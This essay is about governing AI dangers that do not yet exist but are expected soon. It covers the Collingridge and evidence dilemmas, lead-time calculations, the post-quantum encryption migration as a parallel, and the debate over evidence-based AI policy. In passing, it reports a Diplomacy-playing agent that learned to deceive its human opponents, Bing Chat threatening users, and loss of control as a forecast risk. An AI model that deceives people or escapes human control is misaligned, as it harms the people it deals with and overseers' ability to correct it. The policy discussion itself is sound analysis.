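# The "ghost risk" problem: governing dangers that do not yet exist but are expected soon

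## What the problem is and why it is hard

"Ghost risk" is an informal term for a severe danger that no existing AI system can cause but that experts expect within a few years or sooner. Governments usually write rules after harm has occurred. If legislators wait for that to happen with a ghost risk, they may act too late, but acting earlier means relying on a forecast. This difficulty is known as the Collingridge dilemma in the study of technology in general and as the evidence dilemma in recent work on AI policy.

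On 25 July 2023, a US Senate subcommittee heard testimony about a danger that did not yet exist but was expected soon. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, described six months of work with biosecurity specialists on the misuse of biology (Amodei 2023, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*). He said that causing harm with biology takes some knowledge that no textbook or search engine supplies, and that the AI models of 2023 could fill in parts of it, though "incompletely and unreliably". Based on a straightforward extrapolation, he saw a substantial risk that models without proper safeguards would fill in all the missing pieces within two or three years.

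A senator who took this seriously had little to act on. Amodei gave the findings only in outline and offered the details in private. He was also in the business of building the systems in question. He testified that the science of testing such systems was in its infancy, so nobody could promise the subcommittee a reliable sign when the danger came. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, concluded that Congress should hurry. In the hearing record, *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), he repeats the two-year estimate, adds that the true figure may be shorter, and asks colleagues not to delay as they did over social media.

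In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of large AI models to put safeguards in place against catastrophic harm. Governor Newsom (2024) vetoed it. He agreed that the state could not afford to wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill was not based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and capabilities. In the same message, he mentioned with approval more than a dozen newly signed bills on "specific, known risks". The bill's author, Scott Wiener, replied in a California State Senate press release that the state needed safeguards while it still had an opportunity to act before a catastrophe. Both men wanted early action, but they disagreed about how much the state had to know first.

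### Models, tests and thresholds

The International AI Safety Report is the fullest shared account of what people do know. It surveys the scientific evidence and grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England. Its chair is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had testified beside Amodei. More than 100 experts contribute, and more than 30 countries and international bodies nominate its advisory panel, but the writers have full discretion over the text. The report does not recommend policies. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in February 2026 and draws on evidence published before December 2025. It concentrates on "emerging risks", which it defines as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. This is the nearest established term to "ghost risk", but it is broader because some emerging risks are already causing harm.

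An AI model is a computer program, usually one that has learned from data, that takes inputs and produces outputs. An AI system is a model plus whatever makes it usable, such as a chat window and content filters. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes the model as the system's engine. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time, so a model can stop being one within months without changing.

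A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do a specified, often dangerous, task, such as giving substantial help to someone planning a cyberattack. A threshold is a level of capability or risk, fixed in advance, at which somebody must act. Song and colleagues note that evaluation results often serve as the indicator that a model has reached a threshold. Companies base their if-then commitments on evaluations and thresholds, so the commitments are only as reliable as the tests. Bengio and colleagues report an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's performance before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the world.

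### Three stages before any harm

Between the forecast of a danger and the first visible harm lie three stages, and the public sees nothing in any of them.

In the strict sense, a ghost risk is one that no existing system is yet capable of causing. Loss of control was such a risk in early 2026. Bengio and colleagues define this as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. They judged that systems at the time lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. A legislator dealing with such a risk has only trends, partial results and arguments to go on.

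Then some system acquires the capability while few people can use it. Leading companies have internal models more capable than those they offer the public, so a danger can become real inside one company while everyone outside, including legislators, still thinks it is only a prediction. Control is relatively easy at this stage because a handful of organisations hold the model and can withhold it, though the model could be stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of a model up to December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

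Finally, many people can use the capability, but no one has yet seen any harm from it. The surest way to reach this point is an open-weight release, in which a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, for anyone to download. Users can remove the safeguards from such a model more easily than from a closed one, and the developer cannot recall it. Bengio and colleagues report that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks. If the same were true of a dangerous capability, it would be limited to a few organisations for a year at most. The absence of harm after a release is hard to interpret. Perhaps nobody has tried to cause any, or perhaps something else prevents it, such as the difficulty of obtaining materials.

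The stages are harder to tell apart in practice than in theory. In 2025, two years after the Senate hearing, several developers released new models with additional safeguards because their testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Amodei's forecast remained unresolved, because nobody could say with confidence whether models still lacked this capability or millions of users already had models with it, restricted by safeguards. Other forecasts have resolved more clearly, including the one about AI that finds and exploits software flaws, which resolved in 2026.

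### Dangers of other kinds

A ghost risk is easy to confuse with other dangers that call for different treatment, such as present harms, which already have victims. In *What We Don't Know About AI and What It Means for Policy*, Macgillivray (2024), who had worked on AI policy in the Biden administration, gives the example of wrongful arrests that followed from the use of AI. Evidence of such harms already exists, and people disagree about the remedies. Macgillivray argues that nobody knows whether the most frightening capabilities will appear in the next models, several generations later, or never, so policymakers should give much of their attention to harms they can already see. This is sensible advice about present harms, but it leaves open what to do about capabilities that do not yet exist, beyond keeping the rules flexible enough to cope if one appears.

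Reactor meltdowns are rare, but the danger is familiar. The legal scholar Edward Parson points out in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that severe accidents are too few to teach us much directly, but operators track small failures meticulously and engineers build several layers of protection into a limited number of plants. As a result, nuclear power has done far less damage than people feared in the 1970s. A ghost risk has no operating history, so there are no small failures or near misses to learn from.

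Some harms grow slowly. For example, early evidence suggests that relying on AI tools can weaken people's critical thinking. If so, the damage will build up over years, giving researchers time to measure it and schools or employers time to adjust. A ghost risk may leave no such time, because a new model can have a dangerous capability that its predecessor lacked.

There are also dangers that nobody has thought of. Kolt, a legal scholar, borrows the term "black swan" for extreme events that are hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards. As an example of AI's capacity to surprise, Kolt cites an agent trained to play the strategy game Diplomacy that unexpectedly learned to deceive its human opponents. People can prepare for unknown dangers only in general ways. Because a ghost risk has already been identified, researchers can design a test for it and officials can consider what a response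 would involve.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, gave the classic statement of the difficulty in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) sets out the reasoning. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, a society must know that the technology has or will have them, and must be able to change it. The two conditions seldom hold at once. In 1908 it would have been easy to change the design and use of the motor car, but nobody could have foreseen air pollution on the scale that followed, or lead in petrol. By the time everybody could see these effects, whole economies depended on the car. Collingridge called the early problem the "prediction horn" of the dilemma and the late one the "control horn". He wrote that once the consequences are apparent, "control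 has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

Collingridge thought it hopeless to try to predict a technology's harms early, so he looked for ways to keep the technology easy to change later. Since mistakes are certain, he argued, people should prefer decisions whose errors they can discover quickly and correct cheaply. They should also keep other options open and avoid depending on any one technology. Genus and Stirling complain, with some justification, that later writers cite Collingridge's dilemma far more often than they engage with this part of his argument.

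Croy identified a weakness in this remedy: keeping a technology easy to correct costs money, and somebody has to decide how much to spend. Nobody in 1908 could have priced a programme for monitoring air pollution that nobody expected. So the remedy needs some of the foresight that Collingridge had ruled out. Croy answers that foresight is a matter of degree, and that most technologies go through a middle period when people can predict some effects tolerably well and can still change course. The record supports this. Industrial countries cleaned up much of their pollution, as Parson shows, largely because new machines often cause harm through well-understood chemistry. The cases that remain hard include technologies that cause harm through a new mechanism and those with "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities", a fair description of general-purpose AI.

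A ghost risk changes the prediction half of Collingridge's dilemma. No one had the car's harm in mind beforehand, whereas people have already described a ghost risk, sometimes in detail, and are unsure whether and when it will come. This makes the problem somewhat easier. But Collingridge wrote that too little can be known early on "to warrant controlling" a technology, and a description of the harm, which Newsom had heard, does not by itself warrant control.

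### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. Policymakers who act too early may introduce ineffective or harmful measures that become entrenched, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to severe damage.

The evidence dilemma overlaps with Collingridge's but adds a problem that the older version mostly leaves out. In Collingridge's version, ignorance makes it hard to act early, and the technology becomes harder to change with time. In the evidence dilemma, the rules can become harder to change too. The European Union's AI Act may be an example. *The closing window for AI governance*, from the Centre for Future Generations, describes the Act as an important step that will nonetheless be difficult to amend and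 may tie institutions to a path that AI does not follow. A badly aimed law is easy to alter while it is being drafted, but much harder once ministries and companies have organised themselves around it.

Evidence is scarce partly because developers disclose only some of what they know about a model, such as what data they trained it on, what safety problems came up and how it did on internal tests. A legislator may therefore be waiting for evidence that a company already has.

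### What speed adds

Both dilemmas can arise even when a technology develops slowly. The car took decades to become a problem, and governments took decades more to respond. As Parson describes it, millions of dirty cars went on the road before the work of cleaning them up began. This was tolerable because the damage built up gradually. Parson adds that it is tolerable only if nature does not collapse suddenly or suffer irreversible harm.

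AI can advance a long way while legislators are drafting a law to govern it. In his 2023 testimony, Amodei proposed a rough measure of a system's power, which multiplies the number of chips used to train it by their speed and the efficiency of the algorithms. The number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and efficiency was doubling every year. Together these rates imply growth of about 6 to 20 times a year. The AI Act took more than three years to pass, and over three years the same rates compound to growth of about 180 to 8,000 times. This measures what goes into a model, and danger need not rise in proportion.

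Speed matters in comparison with lead time, the time needed to design, adopt and put in place a response. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years. This speed shortens the middle period on which Croy's answer relied. If a capability goes from absent to widespread in less than the lead time, a government that starts when the evidence is good will finish after the capability has spread. An open-weight release makes this worse because it removes the chance of correction all at once, whereas with the car that chance disappeared gradually.

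Evidence also goes out of date faster. By the time independent researchers have studied a model carefully, its developer may have replaced it, and anyone who doubts the findings, whether alarming or reassuring, can say they no longer apply.

Rapid AI progress is a reason to act early, but it also makes early rules go out of date sooner. Several governments base their requirements on how much computation is used to train a model, which was a reasonable proxy for capability when they chose it. Developers have since found that they can improve results by letting a model compute for longer while it answers, and Bengio and colleagues warn that this may undermine thresholds based on training computation.

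## The argument against waiting

People who want governments to act on a ghost risk before the evidence is clear usually rely on some version of this argument:

1. A severe danger is likely enough to arise within a stated period, such as three years.
2. A response takes longer to build than the interval between clear evidence of the danger and the harm.
3. A late response does much less good than a timely one.
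4. Governments or companies can do something useful now at an acceptable cost.

So waiting for clear evidence is a choice with a foreseeable loss. "Clear evidence" here means evidence that would persuade a sceptical legislature, such as a visible incident or a test result that outside experts accept. A legislator who accepts this conclusion still has to decide which measure to take and how much to spend on it. Accepting it mainly affects the burden of proof, because the legislator then has to defend delay like any other policy.

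An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute gives a similar list for "anticipatory ethics", the practice of dealing with a technology's ethical problems before they occur. It recommends looking ahead when progress is rapid, when a discovery may spread through society quickly, when the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and when people have some means of influencing them. The list doesn't include the premise about late responses, but the argument against waiting depends on it, because if a late response worked as well as an early one, rapid progress and high stakes would be no reason to hurry.

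Later sections test whether such dangers are likely enough and whether useful measures are affordable. The two premises about timing come first.

### How early the work has to start

Suppose that a capability doubles every *d* months and that a response takes *L* months. For the response to be ready on the day the capability reaches a dangerous level, work must start *L* months earlier. The capability doubles *L/d* times in that period, so when work starts it stands at 2^(−*L/d*) of the dangerous level. With *L* = 36, slightly less than the EU needed to pass its AI Act, and a doubling time of seven months, the fraction is about 1/35. With a doubling time of four months it is 1/512. Shorter responses allow a much later start:

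| Time the response takes | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 71% | 55% | 35% |
| 12 months | 50% | 30% | 12.5% |
| 36 months | 12.5% | 2.8% | 0.2% |

*Level of the capability, as a share of the dangerous level, at which work must start.*

For example, suppose a model becomes dangerous once it can carry out hacking projects that would take a skilled person 40 hours. If the response takes three years and the length of the projects models can manage doubles every seven months, officials must start when that length is a little over an hour. If it doubles every four months, they must start when it is less than five minutes. Few people find a five-minute task alarming, so a legislator would struggle to win support for a law based on one.

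The evidence dilemma gets worse the faster a capability grows, because work on a law has to start earlier, when the evidence is weaker. If a capability doubles every seven months and a law takes 36 months, a legislature that waits until the capability is at half the dangerous level will be 29 months late. By then the capability will be at nearly 18 times the dangerous level.

Even a large error in estimating the dangerous level has a fairly small effect on when the danger arrives. If the true level is four times as high as officials think, the danger arrives two doublings later, which is 14 months at the slower rate and eight at the faster. Cutting the response from 36 months to 12 gives officials two more years. At the slower rate, they can then wait until the capability is at 30% of the dangerous level, when they will have much more evidence. This is the main benefit of preparing a response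 before anyone decides to use it.

The formula assumes that danger grows in step with some measured capability, which is only roughly true. A plan for a weapon with one step missing may be useless, so a model could supply nine of ten steps without adding much danger and then add a great deal with the tenth. The doubling time also depends on what is measured. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on what would follow if AI took over much of scientific research, combines growth in computing power for training with improvements to algorithms and improvements made after training. The total is equivalent to multiplying training computation by more than 30 each year, or doubling it about every two and a half months, compared with the four or seven months assumed above.

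Tests may also favour tasks that are easy to mark. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers. Even an accurate measure of capability would leave out who has access to the model, what safeguards it has and how well the targets can defend themselves. The fractions in the table therefore give only a rough idea of when to start.

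### Whether the response takes longer than the warning

Technology can speed up even if the people who govern it don't make decisions any faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates this by imagining that the events of 1925 to 2025 happened in ten years. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926 and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

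Institutions also keep fixed schedules. The US drug regulator held a key meeting on emergency approval of Pfizer's COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced the results of its main trial. One possible reason for the delay is that the regulator has to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance.

However, the vaccine example also counts against the premise. The drug regulator took only a month because everybody could see the pandemic. The relevant lead time is how long an alarmed government takes to act, which may be well under 36 months. Even an alarmed government would need time to train inspectors and build secure data centres, though, and a law written in a hurry may be a bad one.

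Waiting for clear evidence works only if governments can act between the evidence and the harm, which is impossible if the harm itself is the first clear evidence. Even if outside experts confirm a dangerous capability as soon as a closed model has it, governments will have less than a year before anyone can download a model with that capability, if open-weight models stay less than a year behind closed ones. Major legislation will usually take longer than that. A company can decide within days not to release a model, and a regulator that already has the power to forbid a release could act nearly as fast.

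The premise is therefore true of only some responses. It is strongest for those that depend on new laws, new equipment or trained staff, and weakest where a few organisations control the technology and somebody already has the authority to stop them.

### Whether a late response does less good

Critics of late action tend to overlook that a rule written after the harm has appeared may be better targeted than an early one, because the people writing it know what they are regulating. The clean-up of industrial pollution came late and still did a great deal of good.

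Acting late works badly when nobody can undo the harm or replace what failed. The Global Risk Institute's *A quantum of prevention for our cyber-security* contrasts malware and software bugs, which a company can remove or patch once it finds them, with a failure of a system's underlying cryptography. That failure has no quick fix unless a replacement is already in place, and replacements generally take years to develop.

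A developer can retrain an AI model that gives bad advice, or withdraw it from its own servers, but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Even then, a rule that comes too late for one model may be in time for the next, more capable one. That helps if the first model does limited damage, but not much if it helps somebody start a pandemic. The premise that a rule made after the harm appears comes too late therefore holds best where the first instance could be catastrophic, and those who use the argument need to show that their danger is of that kind.

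### Quantum computers and today's encryption

Quantum computers that could break today's encryption pose the same kind of danger as a ghost risk, and governments have been preparing for them for more than a decade.

Much secure communication relies on public-key cryptography, which lets two parties who have never met agree on a secret key and lets anyone check a digital signature. RSA, a widely used method, is secure because ordinary computers cannot factor very large numbers in a reasonable time. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could. Quantum computers calculate with qubits, physical systems that can be in a combination of 0 and 1, and no existing machine has enough reliable qubits to break the keys in current use.

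In *Cybersecurity in the Quantum World* (2015), Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, asks readers to imagine that somebody will soon invent a pick that opens any lock. Mosca suggests that most people would change their locks before the first break-in. At a workshop in 2013, Mosca proposed an inequality for working out how soon to start, and returned to the problem in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* (2015). Let *x* be the number of years information must stay secret, *y* the number of years needed to move to new encryption, and *z* the number of years until a quantum computer can break the old encryption. If *x* + *y* > *z*, it is time to worry.

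The secrecy period matters because an eavesdropper can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them when the machine exists. Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later". A message sent just before the migration ends, *y* years from now, must stay secret until *x* + *y* years from now. If the machine arrives before then, the eavesdropper can read the message while it still needs to be secret.

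Suppose that diplomatic messages must stay secret for 25 years, that migration to new encryption takes five years, and that a quantum computer able to break the current encryption arrives in ten. Everything diplomats send during the migration is then at risk. So is everything they sent over the past 15 years, because those messages still have more than ten years of secrecy to run. New encryption cannot protect old messages that an adversary has already recorded. In this case the harm begins before there is clear evidence of a working machine.

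Digital signatures are different, because a forger needs a working quantum computer at the time of the forgery and gains nothing by recording old traffic. The secrecy period for signatures is effectively zero, so there is cause for worry if migration takes longer than building the quantum computer (*y* > *z*).

The US government has set deadlines based on this reasoning. On 22 June 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026). One reason it gives for acting is the risk that adversaries are collecting American data to decrypt later. It directs federal agencies to move their most important systems to quantum-resistant methods of establishing keys by the end of 2030 and to quantum-resistant signatures by the end of 2031. It also calls for a rule requiring contractors to meet the new standards by the end of 2030.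 The agency deadlines exclude national security systems, which have a separate National Security Agency (NSA) programme. New purchases for those systems face a deadline of 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *NSA Warns Future Quantum Computers Could Break Widely Used Public-Key Cryptography* (2026). On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged a faster move, warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications and that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, 2026).

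The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published official standards for the replacement methods in 2024. In October 2026 it issued its final plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). The plan deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main families of public-key methods, after 2030 at every approved key size (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026). This generally means that organisations may still use them at their own risk. NIST will disallow the vulnerable methods altogether after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026). It says the federal deadlines "leave little margin" (Coker, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*, 2026). Canada, Australia, Japan and the UK have set milestones for critical government systems between 2028 and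 2030, and Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare aim to finish by 2029.

These dates give a realistic picture of lead time, and they show that a government can speed up its paperwork far more easily than it can replace equipment. The executive order gave the White House budget office 90 days to issue guidance, and the office issued it in two days, according to *The Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation*, a note from the law firm Wiley. Agencies then have four and a half years to change how their systems establish keys. The NSA was already planning the move when Schneier (2015) wrote *NSA Plans for a Post-Quantum World*, so the response will take about 20 years from those plans to the final ban.

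Schneier once estimated that practical quantum computers were 30 to 40 years away, but he withdrew the estimate because the NSA was acting as though they would come much sooner. Estimates still vary widely. The International Risk Podcast's *Not If, But When* gives Mosca's odds as 10% within five years and about 30% within ten. Ivezic's *Aaronson Warns* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was warning that hardware experts expected a code-breaking machine by around 2029.

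The expected arrival date can also change without anyone building anything. One well-known estimate was that breaking RSA with 2048-bit keys, a common length, would take a million qubits. In October 2026 the company Alice & Bob calculated that 22,593 of its "cat" qubits, which are designed to suppress one type of error, could do it in three days (Ivezic 2026, *Alice & Bob*). Other corrections raise the estimate. The million-qubit figure assumes that every qubit works, and tests on IBM hardware show that defective ones increase the resources needed (Ivezic 2026, *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates*).

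If the machine arrives in 2029, the American deadlines are too late even for information with no secrecy period, because agencies will still be using the old methods. If it arrives in 2040, signatures will be safe, but messages sent in 2030 with a 25-year secrecy period will not be. For long-lived secrets, the case for starting now barely depends on who is right about the date, so a very loose forecast is enough to make the decision.

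The quantum case supports both premises about timing and the premise about useful action. Mathematicians described the danger precisely decades ago, tested replacement encryption exists, and an organisation that migrates unnecessarily loses little beyond money and some computing power. AI dangers seldom have a tested remedy. No standard method exists for keeping control of an AI system much more capable than its operators, so nobody can order agencies to adopt such a method by 2030.

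The secrecy period has a partial counterpart in AI. Developers keep finding ways to get more out of a model after training, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an informal estimate from Anthropic that these methods are equivalent to a threefold efficiency gain each year. A model that is harmless when a developer publishes its weights could therefore become more dangerous later, in the hands of anyone who kept a copy. Testing at release would miss this, much as a message can look secure when someone sends it.

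### Slow adoption

The most developed objection to the argument is that society will have more time than the progress of AI models suggests. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes between inventing AI methods, developing products, and people and firms adopting those products. Each stage has its own speed limit, and a technology changes the economy only when organisations use it widely. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's transformative effects to take decades, as electricity's did.

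Their November 2026 essay with Bommasani keeps this view while accepting that capabilities will continue to improve quickly. In one of its examples, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years, so a burst of discoveries will not cure most diseases overnight. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the speed of human and organisational change will determine how fast society transforms.

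This is a persuasive account of AI's benefits, but harm does not always require wide adoption. A hospital that wants to use a new model has to satisfy regulators, retrain its staff and connect the model to old software, while a criminal who wants to use it to attack the hospital has to do none of this. Misuse becomes a danger once the first few competent people learn to abuse a new capability, which may happen soon after it appears even if the average firm takes 20 years to adopt the technology.

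Adoption can also be fast where distribution channels already exist. The Knight Institute's essay on anticipatory ethics points out that the research behind Google's search engine took around five years to reach hundreds of millions of people. By 2010, new methods for predicting which advertisements people would click could go from a research conference to 700 million Facebook users within months. A company that has already built AI into its software can upgrade the model with a routine update. The essay predicts slow adoption in some fields and almost immediate adoption in others.

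Slow organisations also delay defence. Governments, hospitals and water companies all have to adopt new protections, and the quantum case shows how long that takes even with a finished standard and a presidential order. If organisational change takes decades, it lengthens the response as well as the warning. Whether society gains or loses time overall depends on whether the danger has to pass through the same slow organisations as the defence.

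Narayanan and Kapoor also describe their forecast as the median outcome and do not put probabilities on the alternatives. Someone can accept that slow change is most likely and still think a sudden danger has a one-in-ten chance, which may be enough to support the argument against waiting.

The objection remains strong for dangers that work through mass use, such as job losses or growing dependence on AI advice, because governments are likely to see the harm building up and have time to respond. Its proponents still want governments to act. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend reducing uncertainty and building resilience, the ability of society to absorb and recover from harm. They warn that drastic measures to control superintelligent AI would make matters worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They mainly dispute which early measures are worth taking.

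### Tiny probabilities of huge harm

Some critics distrust any argument that joins an uncertain danger to an enormous loss, because such arguments seem able to justify anything. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back tomorrow with a much larger reward. Pascal is almost sure that this is a lie, but the mugger keeps raising the promised reward. If Pascal decides by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability, he has to hand over the wallet once the reward is large enough, even though he has almost no chance of receiving it.

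A legislature could make the same mistake. Human extinction would kill about eight billion people, so a one-in-a-billion chance of it amounts to eight expected deaths, which would justify a modest programme at most. If the legislature also counts a million billion people who might otherwise live in the future, the same chance amounts to a million expected deaths, even though the evidence about the danger has not changed.

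The argument against waiting avoids this trap if its advocates take "likely enough" in the first premise to mean a probability that would persuade a sensible person to act when the stakes are ordinary. A 10% chance that somebody will be able to read a government's secrets within five years meets that standard, even without considering future generations. Governments already build flood defences against events with a 1% chance of happening in any given year.

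When a probability is very small, evidence also seldom shows whether an action would help or do harm. Pascal has no better reason to think that a stranger will reward him for giving up his wallet than that another will reward him for keeping it. Likewise, if the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion, a law meant to reduce it might just as easily increase it, for example by pushing developers to a country with weaker safeguards. When a danger is substantial and well described, people can at least argue from evidence about whether a measure would help.

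This reply does not settle cases where experts disagree about the probability by several orders of magnitude, as they do over loss of control. Someone who puts the chance at 10% is making an ordinary argument about a serious danger, while someone who demands sweeping measures at one in a million is relying on the size of the stakes. Critics who call the whole subject a Pascal's mugging assume that the probability is tiny, which is the point in dispute, but the charge does fit advocates who answer every doubt about likelihood with a larger estimate of the harm. A fair check on any proposed measure is whether it would still seem worthwhile if only people alive today counted.

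### The claim of present harms

People already harmed by AI can argue that they should come first. Macgillivray's advice to concentrate on harms that policymakers can already see is a moderate version of this argument. The Knight Institute's essay on anticipatory ethics sets out harsher ones, including that warnings about powerful future systems lend credibility to the sales pitch of the companies that build them by repeating it. Another is that a fixation on the worst outcomes gives no guidance for the more likely futures in which society avoids catastrophe but still changes a great deal. Critics of nanotechnology research faced much the same complaints in the 2000s.

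The essay replies that some harms are modest today because people foresaw them. Its example is discrimination by machine-learning systems that help make decisions about people. Researchers showed early on that careless use of these systems would produce predictable biases. They proposed ways to reduce the bias and argued against using systems that nobody could repair. The essay credits this work with keeping the damage smaller than the research literature had led people to fear. This is plausible, though nobody can observe how much discrimination there would have been without the warnings. If the essay is right, some of the work on today's harms began before those harms occurred.

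A government that delays action on a ghost risk by a year may lose any chance to prevent the harm. With a present harm such as wrongful arrests, people suffer during the delay, but the government can still fix the problem afterwards. This difference can justify dealing with the ghost risk sooner, even for someone who thinks the present harm matters more.

Ghost risks still compete with existing problems for officials' attention. Legislatures have limited time, and few officials understand AI well, so time spent on a danger that never arrives is taken from people with a real grievance. The argument against waiting justifies spending some of that time on a ghost risk, but how much depends on the probability, the cost and what else the officials could be doing.

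### Dangers of unknown shape

Preparing for something that nobody can describe may also seem pointless. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the present to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when it would have been useful to think about what an industrial world would look like but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. Similarly, they decline to look beyond a world in which AI is far more advanced than it is today but people remain in control.

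The Knight Institute's essay on anticipatory ethics accepts the limit and tries to locate it. It proposes a "technological horizon", the range of possible futures that people can understand reasonably well from what they know of current AI and current institutions. Within the horizon, the essay recommends asking what hazards would arise if today's systems gained new capabilities that are realistic for them. This is easier than predicting what will happen overall. For example, AI agents might remain too unreliable for serious work, match a competent person at a computer, or go far beyond that. People can work out what each outcome would mean for bank security without knowing which will happen.

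A ghost risk usually lies within the horizon because people have already identified it. This weakens the objection, but some descriptions of a risk are more useful than others. If the risk is described as "a model that guides a novice through making a known pathogen", officials know what to test for and which suppliers to watch. The description "a system that escapes human control" is less useful because it covers many different events, and a measure that would stop one might do nothing about another.

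The horizon is a forecast, and recent forecasts have been wrong. According to the essay, many people in mid-2022 thought real competence with language would require artificial general intelligence (AI with the full breadth of human ability). Language models then became fluent without it. The essay leaves open whether the most transformative AI systems lie inside the horizon or beyond it. Governments can make only general preparations for whatever lies beyond, and they cannot use the argument against waiting to decide which specific rule to pass.

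## What can count as evidence before any harm

Legislators who accept the argument against waiting still have to tell serious forecasts from groundless ones. Because a ghost risk has no record of past damage, they must rely on other evidence, such as theory, tests of AI models and experiments with volunteers. Experts disagree about how much of this evidence a government needs before imposing costly rules.

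### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Five days before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, 17 researchers published a short statement on how to regulate AI, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They accepted that much riskier models were likely in the near future. But they argued that the evidence of risk behind any "highly committal" policy "should meet a high evidentiary standard", because a major law based on a poor understanding of the danger may do more harm than good. They wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what people can already do with older tools such as search engines.

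Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a standard of proof favours inaction, because the evidence governments receive is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, fixed Bing Chat after it threatened some users in 2023 but never published a report on the causes. Researchers tend to study whatever is easy to measure, and many have worked for or taken money from the companies that new rules would affect. Past records also can't include a kind of accident that hasn't happened yet. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth in 1986, and those successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings.

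Casper and colleagues add that industries have often demanded more evidence in order to delay regulation, as they did in debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. They quote similar remarks from a doctor testifying about tobacco in 1965, an opponent of climate action in 1990, and members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 in 2024. The resemblance is striking but proves little, since people resisting a false alarm would use much the same words.

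Tobacco and oil are also imperfect parallels for a ghost risk, because companies in both industries obscured evidence that already existed. Smokers were already dying when the tobacco companies began to spread doubt, and oil companies had good forecasts of global warming that they played down in public. With a ghost risk, some of the evidence may not exist anywhere, even inside the companies. The comparisons therefore make a strong case for forcing companies to disclose what they know, but a weaker one for acting before that evidence exists.

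Casper and colleagues also argue mainly for disclosure. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a rule requiring nutrition labels concerns process. They argue that ignorance of the risks can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, but is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because those rules produce the missing information.

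Casper and colleagues propose 15 such measures, starting with government institutes that study risks and test systems. Developers would have to register frontier models, describe each model's purpose and basic features, assess its risks, admit outside assessors and explain how they plan to reduce the dangers. They would also report on the model's use after release, their security, their computing resources, their shutdown procedures and any serious incidents. The public would see redacted versions of these documents, the authorities would see them in full, and courts could compare one developer's records with another's. The list also includes labels on AI-generated content and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, as of February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of the measures and the United States one.

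One practical reason to require paperwork is that lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the document in court. Without a legal duty to investigate and record risks, a developer may be better off not looking too closely for them. A duty changes that incentive, although a developer could still choose tests that it expects its model to pass. Casper and colleagues expect the burden to be small, since the worst likely outcome is some unnecessary paperwork and the largest developers have already promised to do much of it.

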